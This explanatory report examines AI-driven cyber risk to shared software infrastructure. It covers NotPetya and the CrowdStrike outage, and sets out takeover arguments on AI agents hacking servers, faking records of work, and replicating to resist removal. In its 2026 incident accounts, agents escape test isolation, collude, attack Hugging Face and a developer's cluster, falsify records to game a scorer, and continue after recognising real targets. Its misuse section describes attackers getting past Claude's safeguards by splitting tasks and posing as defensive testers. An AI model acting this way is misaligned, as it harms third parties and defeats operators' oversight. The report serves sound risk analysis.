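# Cyber risk from highly capable AI and the failure of software-dependent infrastructure

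## How shared software makes societies vulnerable

Power companies, banks, ports, hospitals and government offices run largely on the same software. A handful of firms supply most of the operating systems, security programs and cloud computing that large organisations use. This saves money and mostly works, but a single fault can stop organisations that have nothing else in common. Computer security specialists have dealt with this problem for decades. AI safety researchers took it up more recently, because AI systems now find flaws in software, and write the code to exploit them, faster than people can repair the flaws. These researchers worry about a disruption widespread and long enough to harm a whole society.

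### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. Most vulnerabilities begin as a programmer's mistake, which can go unnoticed for years. A researcher who wants the flaw fixed will usually tell the software's maintainers privately and publish only after a fix exists or an agreed deadline passes. This is called coordinated disclosure, and the agreed period of secrecy is an embargo. The maintainers write a patch, an update that removes the flaw, but it protects a machine only after the machine's owner installs it. The flaw also gets an entry, known as a CVE, in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. An attacker who finds a flaw will instead keep it secret and write an exploit, which is working code or a method that uses the vulnerability. A flaw is called a zero-day if it becomes known or an attacker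 uses it before a fix exists.

One flaw in Windows went through all of these stages, and most were handled badly. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), a Columbia University case study, traces the flaw to an old component that lets computers on a network share access to one another. The US National Security Agency found the flaw, built an exploit for it called EternalBlue, and kept the exploit secret for five years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it. Microsoft, which had reportedly received a warning, had already issued a patch for newer versions of Windows. Some older versions got one only after the leak, and the oldest never did. In May, the WannaCry ransomware (malicious software that scrambles a victim's files and demands payment) used EternalBlue to spread to as many as 10,000 computers an hour. It hit FedEx and Britain's National Health Service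 and caused about $4 billion in losses. Even after that, millions of systems remained unpatched. On newer machines the flaw was strictly no longer a zero-day, since a fix existed. The damage came both from the years of secrecy and from owners' failure to install the fix in the months when it was available.

The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* lists several reasons why organisations don't update their software. The people in charge of security may have forgotten that a system exists, or its manufacturer may have gone out of business. Rules on medical devices and similar equipment can make updates difficult. Testing takes work, and one update may require several others. Many firms also reportedly hold back for fear that an update will interfere with software they depend on. A trailing-edge organisation, one with old software, few security staff and slow patching, may face all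 of these problems at once. Large, rich companies also run outdated software. The shipping company Maersk still had servers running Windows 2000 in the period before 2017. According to Steinberg and colleagues, its technical staff had planned and budgeted a security redesign, but it never went ahead because it did not count towards the performance targets that set IT executives' pay.

Nobody can install every patch at once. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities (CVEs) disclosed in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or a little over 1% (The Straits Times, *Patching in the AI age*, 2026). The true share could be higher, because the count leaves out exploitation that nobody noticed. Part of a defender's difficulty is knowing which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit.

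### Office computers and the machines that run pumps

The computers discussed so far handle information, such as email, bookings, payroll and websites. Operational technology means computers that control physical processes, such as pumps, turbines and circuit breakers. A fault in these computers can directly cut off water or electricity. Operators tend to keep such equipment for decades and often cannot patch it without stopping the plant, so old flaws last longer. But installations differ from site to site, so an attacker who gets into one may not know how to operate another.

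A physical service can also stop when its operational technology is unaffected. When malware wiped the computers at Maersk's terminals, crane operators could not load or unload ships, and staff could not easily work out where containers should go next. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of Southwest Airlines, whose crew-scheduling system collapsed for several days in December 2022 after a blizzard. The airline cancelled more than 15,000 flights, although no attacker was involved and nothing was wrong with the aeroplanes.

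The same essay argues that electricity grids, water treatment, air traffic control and ports all depend on vulnerable systems, and that they rarely fail mainly because capable attackers, for now only states, hold back. It calls this a "cyberattack overhang". The idea is plausible but hard to test, because failures would also be rare if attacks on infrastructure were harder to carry out than a list of known flaws suggests.

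### Why failures arrive together

Suppose that each of ten hospitals loses its computers on one day in a hundred, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is one in 10²⁰, which is effectively never. If all ten also install the same security program, and it takes down their computers on one day in a thousand, they will all fail together about once every three years, even though each one is only slightly less reliable than before. This is called correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. It matters because emergency plans tend to assume that failures are independent. For example, a hospital in trouble sends its ambulances to the next hospital, which may be down too if both rely on the same software.

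Two events, an attack and an accident, show how this plays out.

**NotPetya.** On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malicious software meant to cripple Ukrainian organisations. It entered through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that about a million businesses, some 80% of those in Ukraine, used to pay their taxes. The attackers had broken into the firm that made the program and tampered with its updates, so customers who followed the standard advice to keep software up to date installed the malware themselves. It then spread using EternalBlue and passwords collected from infected machines. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) explains that the passwords let it infect even computers that had the Windows patch against EternalBlue. Victims saw a ransom demand, but paying could not have recovered their data.

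The infection reached multinationals through their Ukrainian offices. At Maersk, which accounted for nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, 17 of 76 ports stopped operating. The company had set up its roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that determine which users may reach which systems, so that each could restore the others, but it had no plan for losing all of them at once. Only one survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had disconnected the office, and employees carried its data to Britain by hand. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but full recovery took nearly two months, according to Steinberg and colleagues. Staff at FedEx's European subsidiary were still doing some work manually six weeks after the attack.

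The White House put the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. Crosignani and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, identified eight listed companies that the attack hit directly and estimated that those companies' customers lost $7.3 billion, about four times what the eight reported losing themselves. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The economists found no significant effect on the customers' own customers or on the eight companies' suppliers, which counts against the idea that losses from a cyberattack spread through an economy without limit. But banks were still working during NotPetya, and the affected customers got through partly by drawing on bank credit.

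How far a company had integrated its own systems also affected how much it lost. The advertising group WPP, whose systems were not fully integrated, lost about $15 million. The drug maker Merck lost about $670 million in 2017 and could not fill orders for some vaccines.

**The CrowdStrike outage.** CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of intrusion, and regularly sends it new detection rules in configuration files. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a bug in the company's checking tool let a defective file through on 19 July 2024, and Windows crashed on machines that loaded it. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The company released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to detection rules,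 because they were meant to go out quickly. CrowdStrike later promised to release those in stages too.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But these machines belonged to large enterprises that run critical services. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports an insurer's estimate that a quarter of Fortune 500 companies, including every airline on the list, had disruptions. Rogelberg's *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say* (2024) reports that Delta cancelled 7,000 flights over five days, which its chief executive said cost the airline $500 million.

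For hospitals, there is better evidence than company statements. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, were already scanning American hospitals' internet-facing systems to detect ransomware. On the day of the outage, they detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals for which they had data (34%). Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 were directly involved in patient care, including systems for fetal monitoring and viewing scans. The scans detect only whether a system responds over the internet, so they cannot show how staff coped or whether any patient was harmed.

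Repair was slow because the fix could not reach crashed computers over the network, so somebody had to go to each one. Even so, in one of the two sets of hospital measurements, 58% of services came back within six hours, while about 8% stayed down for more than two days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the crash. By comparison, *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the same incident, reports that when a successful attack forces a hospital onto its emergency procedures, they last for more than 24 days on average. The difference is understandable, because after the CrowdStrike crash the data were intact, there was no intruder to find and remove, and the company that had caused the fault was helping to repair it.

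### What counts as harm to a society

Both events cost billions, and people got through both of them. Whether they count as harm to society depends on the definition. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, call a harm "societal-scale" when it falls on a society as a whole as opposed to individual persons. They include damage to a large system such as finance or the global supply chain, and also harm to individuals once it is widespread enough. They set no number. Their main interest is in who is accountable, and they sort the risks from AI into six types accordingly:

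- **Diffusion of responsibility.** No single group answers for the technology. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when many firms' trading programs interacted and took over $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes.
- **Bigger than expected.** The creators expected no major effect on society.
- **Worse than expected.** The creators wanted a large effect and did not foresee that it would be harmful.
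- **Wilful indifference.** The creators foresaw harm and accepted it as a side effect of profit or influence.
- **Criminal weaponisation.** Criminals or terrorists build AI in order to do harm.
- **State weaponisation.** States do so, in war or law enforcement.

The scheme is exhaustive because its types are the possible outcomes of a series of yes-or-no questions, and it includes disasters that nobody intended. Apart from the flash-crash type, it sorts disasters by the intentions of the AI system's creators, which makes some cyberattacks hard to classify. If a gang uses a commercial chatbot to break into a power company, the attack does not fit neatly under criminal weaponisation, because the company that built the chatbot meant no harm. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the scheme also does not distinguish catastrophes by whether humans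 take part in causing them, or how many do.

Developers and legislators use numerical thresholds to define serious harm, but their thresholds differ widely. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to decide which capabilities need safeguards, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's frontier AI law of the same year sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An AI-enabled attack that caused $10 billion in losses, as NotPetya did, could pass California's threshold if those losses counted as property damage, but would fall well short of OpenAI's.

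*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A catastrophic risk affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, while an existential risk is one from which people cannot recover. The paper gives crippling a nation's financial systems or infrastructure as an example of a catastrophe, but this fits poorly with its one-tenth threshold because only India and China have that many people.

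The severity of a software failure is better judged by how long it lasts than by how much money it costs. The least severe level is costly disruption, which lasts for hours or weeks while people work around it, as in NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage. Next is prolonged failure of essential services, in which electricity, water, payments or hospital care stay down across a large area for longer than the generators, stocks and paper records hold out. The most severe is collapse without recovery, in which a society has lost the ability to rebuild what failed. The levels differ mostly in whether the means of repair survive. Maersk recovered from NotPetya by telephoning hundreds of offices, hiring consultants and flying in a man with a hard drive. All of that relied on phones, airlines and electricity that NotPetya had not disrupted, and we can learn little from either event about a failure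 that disabled those as well.

Writers on the subject describe three routes to the more serious levels. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system might act against its operators' intent in a way they cannot readily stop. In Axios' *The Big One*, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, raises a version of this in which a state breaks into food or water systems and then loses control of the AI agent it used. In the second, people might deliberately use AI to attack infrastructure, including groups that previously lacked the ability and have less to fear from retaliation. The third involves no attacker, only faults and hasty repairs in systems that everyone shares. Experts quoted in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) favour this explanation for the outages of November 2026, whose causes remain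 unclear. An opposing view, which applies to all three routes, is that defenders will gain most from AI, because a software owner could find the same flaws before an attacker's AI does, and even a perfect attacker could not exploit a program with no flaws left.

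## Misaligned AI as the attacker

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something its developers and operators do not want. Long before any AI could hack well, researchers argued that a misaligned system would turn to hacking. Two well-known versions of the argument are the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes.

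### From a goal to a takeover

Bostrom held that an AI could be dangerous without being hostile to anyone. A sufficiently capable AI would have reason to gather resources and prevent its own shutdown under almost any goal, because money and computing power usually help and it will fail if somebody switches it off. Hacking is an obvious way to do both, since computing power, bank accounts and off switches are mostly controlled by software. This reasoning applies only to a system whose goal outlasts a single task and whose training has not given it values that rule out theft. Karnofsky leaves the question of motive for other essays and asks whether AI systems would win if, for some reason, people kept building ones that worked together to overthrow humanity.

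Bostrom's takeover scenario relies on superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond any human's. In Karnofsky's summary, such a system could break into software across the world, design better versions of itself, manipulate people, make a fortune and invent new weapons. It would also plan well enough never to attempt a takeover that people could detect and stop.

Karnofsky thinks that AI systems no cleverer than people could also win, because there could be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes that the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing power used to train it would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or to run 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google, and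 the copies could earn money to rent more computers. The inputs are rough, and if the system needed ten times as much computing power to run, there would be a tenth as many copies. Somebody would also have to choose to run them all, though Karnofsky expects companies to do this because it would be profitable.

Hacking is central to Karnofsky's case that people might not be able to stop misaligned AI systems by turning off the servers. The systems might find flaws in their own company's servers and use them to fake evidence of ordinary work while the machines did something else. They might also deceive, threaten or pay people to rent servers for them elsewhere. In Karnofsky's view, keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger, because it would leave a lot of unused computing power for one escaped system to take. That system could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then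 start earning money and rent more. To an outsider, this might look like a few people renting computers to trade shares.

The last step is to disable the opposition. Once the AI systems have a base that nobody can shut down, they might build weapons, or hack into so many of the world's computers that they could disable or control most of the equipment other people have.

The early steps of this argument are easy to believe because human criminals and spies already do much of what it describes, such as breaking into servers and renting others under false names. The later steps depend heavily on the AI systems all taking the same side. If half of those 300 million copies were guarding networks for their owners, the number of copies would no longer be enough to show that the attackers would win. Karnofsky considers this objection and replies that a balance of power does not help if AI systems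 collectively have different goals from humans and coordinate. This is true but restates his starting assumption. He also says almost nothing about how control of computers would lead to control of a country, and he calls his account of how the systems would avoid shutdown "necessarily speculative".

### Starting from a weapon

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, object that Bostrom and several later writers show only that a catastrophe is conceivable. These writers say that a misaligned superintelligence would clash with human interests and might use computer networks to do harm, but they don't explain how it would turn a bad goal into large-scale damage. Dubber and Lazar think this vagueness matters in practice, because a government that hears only of a chain of uncertain steps ending in superintelligence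 may reasonably decide to wait. They do not discuss Karnofsky, who is more specific about how an AI would keep itself running, but the same objection applies to his final step.

Their alternative begins with a military AI cyber agent, a weapon that a state builds to plan and carry out cyber operations with no human directing it. Its makers designed it to attack power, fuel or water supplies, so nobody has to explain why it would want to. Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why states would build one. A state could coerce others by threatening to cut off civilian services. An agent that could retaliate after its government had been destroyed or isolated would also deter attack, which might appeal most to smaller countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. States that fear falling behind may field such agents before testing them properly.

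To assess feasibility, the paper goes through a standard seven-step description of a cyberattack, from gathering information about a target to achieving the attacker's aim. Dubber and Lazar cite existing AI tools that can do every step but the last independently or nearly so. The last step requires the agent to decide for itself what to do once it is inside. In 2025 they considered an agent that could do this reliably technically possible but not yet a reality, and they acknowledged that there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

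A military drone that escapes control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. Software has no such limit, and Dubber and Lazar describe how an escaped agent could make itself very hard to remove:

- **Replication.** The agent copies itself into many networks, so seizing one machine achieves little.
- **Distribution.** A single copy runs in pieces on machines in different places, with no central computer to find.
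- **Redundancy.** Several machines store each piece, so the remaining machines can replace whatever defenders delete.

Redundancy can make an AI agent much harder to remove. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent needs all ten of its pieces to work, and that defenders clean 90% of infected machines at random. If five machines hold each piece, a given piece has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being lost, and the agent has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of surviving intact. If 50 machines hold each piece, the chance of losing a given piece falls to about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰), and the agent has a 95% chance of surviving. A clean-up that looks nearly complete could therefore fail. Dubber and Lazar say that full removal might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

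One objection they answer is that AI agents are too unreliable to operate unsupervised. They reply that network traffic follows well-specified rules, which makes it easier for software to interpret than a battlefield, and that WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion in damage with no ability to adapt. The worms are good evidence that simple code can spread, but weaker evidence that a complicated agent can stay organised for months.

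Another objection is that modern AI models are so large that defenders would notice them being copied. Dubber and Lazar point to several thefts in which attackers moved hundreds of gigabytes without being detected in time. They add that an agent could install itself fully only where there was enough spare computing power and leave tiny programs elsewhere. But this reduces the number of places where the agent can run its model, and owners of expensive AI chips have a reason to notice when someone else uses them. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that running a model in pieces over slow, unreliable connections would limit its speed and stealth, but they treat these as engineering problems that well-resourced states could solve within a few years.

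Some argue that a ban would be hard to verify, because a state that reveals its exploits makes them useless. Code also spreads more easily than uranium, as the Shadow Brokers leak showed.

The paper is strongest on why a runaway agent would be difficult to remove. It is less specific about how the agent would get away from its operators, mentioning only a deployment that goes wrong or an escape during development. So although it replaces Bostrom's assumption about motive with a more believable one, it still needs a failure of control at the start. What it does show is that much of the argument can do without superintelligence:

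| Step | Does it need superintelligence? |
|---|---|
| Breaking into many organisations | No. Many have known flaws that nobody has patched. |
| Copying itself to other computers | No. A model is a set of files, though it needs powerful chips to run. |
| Paying for more servers | No. Karnofsky assumes only human-level skill. |
| Surviving a determined clean-up | Disputed. Dubber and Lazar think that improvements to existing techniques would be enough. |
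| Disabling opponents' equipment worldwide | Unclear. Bostrom relies on superior intelligence, Karnofsky on huge numbers of copies. |
| Always out-planning everyone trying to stop it | Yes. |

An AI could therefore do serious damage to infrastructure well before it could take over the world.

### What agents did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two developers and a government institute disclosed that AI agents (models that plan and act over many steps) had targeted real organisations without permission. All the cases happened during tests of their hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

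The largest involved OpenAI. In July the company was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents ran on isolated virtual computers without internet access and were meant to work alone. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve in the expected way. Agents stuck on these tasks discovered that they could use a shared store of software packages to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

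About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

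The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reports that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, in six runs. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The outcomes differed:

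- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on anyway.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, where it remained for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to go further into that company's systems.
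- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better once they realise a target is real, but accepts that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish this.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. In ten of 122 test runs with seven models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that 17 of these came from Mythos 5, and that one sequence was the clearest case AISI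 had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The agent tried to get code past the human maintainer of a software project, who rejected it. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), says that the attempts failed and that the institute knows of no real-world harm.

AISI accepts part of the blame. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of the technical report that the institute had not told the agents what they must not do online. The rate of ten runs in 122 is therefore a poor guide to how often agents would misbehave in ordinary use, where they have clearer instructions and working safeguards.

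### How far the incidents support the argument

These cases show that agents can now carry out a long intrusion into a real company without a human choosing the target or directing the steps. This was still uncertain when Dubber and Lazar wrote. The agents' skill in controlled tests is a separate question, and their motives are harder to judge from these incidents.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. The agents already knew how to produce the flags. But some had read the benchmark's published paper, and the group came to believe that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flags in the approved way. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they already had.

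The investigators also had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. More relevant to Bostrom's argument, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access that might be useful to the "collective". This is close to what Bostrom predicted, because agents that started out trying to pass a test came to want resources that would help with many goals. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says he expects agents to move on from seizing internet access to seizing energy or computing power, though he adds that "we're not there yet".

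Other behaviour fits the takeover argument less well. The agents worked hard to falsify records of their actions, but they did it to fool the scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to hide from people. The agents also didn't consistently protect themselves. Some knowingly ruined their own chances, and even crashed their own machines, to gather information for the others. The attack faded when a large share of the agents stopped running at once early on 12 July, probably because something external had shut them down. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out or pursued a goal of its own, and considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.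 Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and it is easier to accept for the model that stopped than for Opus 4.7, which kept going after recognising that its target was real.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did, and that no agent tried to alert a human. Agents also took instructions from one another too readily. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

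This evidence has important gaps. OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, which ended at 13 July and did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out the week in which agents took over part of OpenAI's own network. That episode most resembles Karnofsky's picture of AI systems taking control of their developer's servers, and no outside group has reported on why the agents did it. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of the same model had joined the attack, and they say they cannot rule out deception in its analysis.

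OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software instead of the test setup could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what these models can do when safeguards fail than of how they usually behave. Even so, one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

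In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems mostly behave well until they can win, and scattered incidents along the way do not persuade people to stop using them. A few contained break-ins fit that scenario, but they also fit the explanation that developers gave impossible tasks to persistent agents on badly isolated computers and then fixed the problem. Agents with long-running jobs and no pressure to pass a test would provide better evidence. If those agents also collected credentials they did not need, or took steps to prevent their own shutdown, the second explanation would be much harder to believe.

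### Harm without hostility

AI agents without hostile aims can still damage infrastructure, although none of the 2026 reports describes damage to a public service. On 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, the volume of agent activity overwhelmed OpenAI's software package store and took it offline. There is no sign that any agent intended this. The malicious package from Anthropic's test ran on 15 systems because their owners happened to install it, and Claude had not known that the security company it stole from existed.

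There was also at least one near miss. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that held a key it could have used to reboot or delete running Hugging Face servers. It noted the ethical risk and left the servers alone, but continued to use stolen credentials. Hugging Face was fortunate that the agent made this choice, since about 700 agents took part and another might have chosen differently. If the agents had believed that the scorer's secrets were in a hospital's network, the same kind of access could have interrupted care, particularly if they had thought the hospital was part of a simulation, as Claude did with real companies.

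Still, accidental damage of this kind would probably be easier to repair than a deliberate attack. An agent looking for test answers has no reason to destroy backups or to return after defenders have removed it, and it stops when its run ends. Staff could then restore systems, or switch to manual operation where that is still possible. A failure lasting months would probably require an agent that kept resisting repair. Dubber and Lazar's military agent would be designed to do this, but a misaligned agent would do it only if keeping its access had become one of its goals.

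## People using AI to attack infrastructure

Misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, may become a danger sooner than misaligned AI. The AI needs no aims of its own, because a person who wants to cut off a city's water already has the motive and may lack only the skill. It also doesn't have to be better than a competent human hacker.

### Why misuse may come first

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al.) was published in 2018, when no AI could write a useful program unaided. It describes a trade-off between how many people an attacker can target and how well each attack works. A fraudster can send one crude email to a million people, or study a single engineer and write a message that she will believe. The second method works much more often but takes skilled labour. If AI does that labour, an attacker can send convincing, personal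 messages to many people. Brundage and colleagues expected that more people would then be able to carry out a given attack, that each could do it more often, and that more targets would be worth attacking.

The last of these effects matters a lot for infrastructure, much of which belongs to small organisations. Suppose a gang has a one in ten chance of getting $50,000 out of a small water utility, so the attempt is worth $5,000 on average. If it takes a skilled intruder two weeks at $4,000 a week, the gang loses money on average and looks for a richer victim. If AI cuts the work to one day, the labour costs $800 and the gang makes $4,200 on average. The utility is then worth attacking, even though its security hasn't changed.

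Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, put more weight on the few people who want to do harm on a huge scale. Their discussion of malicious use opens with Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The worry is that as more people gain a dangerous ability, it becomes more likely that someone will use it, even if nearly all of them never would. If ten organisations in the world could shut down a large city's water supply, and each had a 1% chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one would try is about 10%. With a thousand such organisations, an attempt would be almost certain.

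*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states able to damage a rival's power grid have a strong reason not to, since the rival could do the same to them. A terrorist group may have no grid, ports or banks to lose. The paper therefore recommends deterring states but keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as governments try to do with nuclear material. If the Center for AI Safety is right about the cyberattack overhang, infrastructure becomes much less safe once people with no reason to hold back can attack it.

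This argument has fewer uncertain steps than the one about misaligned AI, since people have been attacking infrastructure for years. But all three works are more specific about what AI would make possible than about how many people would want to do it, and the arithmetic above depends on that number. If only one in 100,000 newly capable groups would try in a given year, a thousand such groups would add about a 1% risk of an attempt that year. An attempt may also fail, or affect only one small utility. Widespread harm would require hitting many places at once or causing lasting damage. A study by the research organisation GovAI examines that possibility for the power grid.

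### Criminals, small groups and leading states

Criminal gangs mostly want money, and a victim that can never recover cannot pay them. They also fear the police more than a military response. They can still cause outages they didn't plan. In 2021 the DarkSide gang attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for several days. DarkSide then said it had wanted to make money, not to create problems for society. AI would let gangs like this attack more organisations, including ones whose importance they don't understand.

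Small political groups fit the misuse argument most closely, since some of them want disruption for its own sake and lack skill. HSToday's *Joint Advisory Flags Pro-Russia Hacktivist Threats to Critical Infrastructure* describes a warning that American and allied agencies issued in December 2025. Pro-Russia activists had been getting into control equipment at sites such as water plants and oil wells through poorly protected remote-access connections. They picked targets that were easy to reach, and they exaggerated or invented some of their successes to get attention. Nick Andersen of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said the groups had shown "intent and capability to inflict tangible harm". The article doesn't mention any use of AI, but it suggests that AI might help such groups most after they get in, since a person looking at a pump's control screen for the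 first time may not know how to cause damage that the operators can't quickly undo.

Leading states have the most skill and patience. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting UK infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and linked about 75% of them to hostile states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In 2025 the NCSC expected only highly capable states to make full use of AI in advanced operations, while other groups would adapt commercial and open models. Some states also adapt these models. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been retraining open models for intelligence work instead of building their own.

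States are therefore the most able to cause a prolonged failure, though in peacetime they have good reasons not to. Much of what they do is spying, or gaining access they could use in a war. According to the misuse argument, the same ability will pass to people with less restraint. This has not yet appeared in the British figures, but the NCSC judged in 2025 that the spread of AI tools was "highly likely" to give a wider range of states and other groups the ability to break into systems.

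Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. On 26 and 27 July 2026, at least 30 cyber incidents hit local water systems in the United States. Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026) says that security experts suspected a link to Iran, but federal officials did not formally link the incidents to Iran, and President Trump said he did not think Iran was involved. If AI helps more groups carry out such attacks, each attack will have more suspects, and even states may find it easier to attack without being blamed.

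### Attacks with AI's help so far

The best-known case was espionage, not sabotage. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

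The attackers succeeded in only a few cases. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. The group also relied mostly on existing hacking tools. Some outside researchers doubted the account because Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same intruders. If the account is accurate, the campaign shows that AI can multiply the work of an already capable group, but it is weaker evidence of what a beginner could do.

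Dragos, a company that specialises in protecting industrial equipment, examined how an attacker used Claude in an intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker, who was also breaking into Mexican government bodies, got into the utility's office network. Claude recognised that one system there might give access to the industrial control systems, which an ordinary data thief might not have noticed or seen as important. Claude then helped with attempts to guess the system's password. The attempts failed, so an ordinary login kept the attacker from reaching the control systems.

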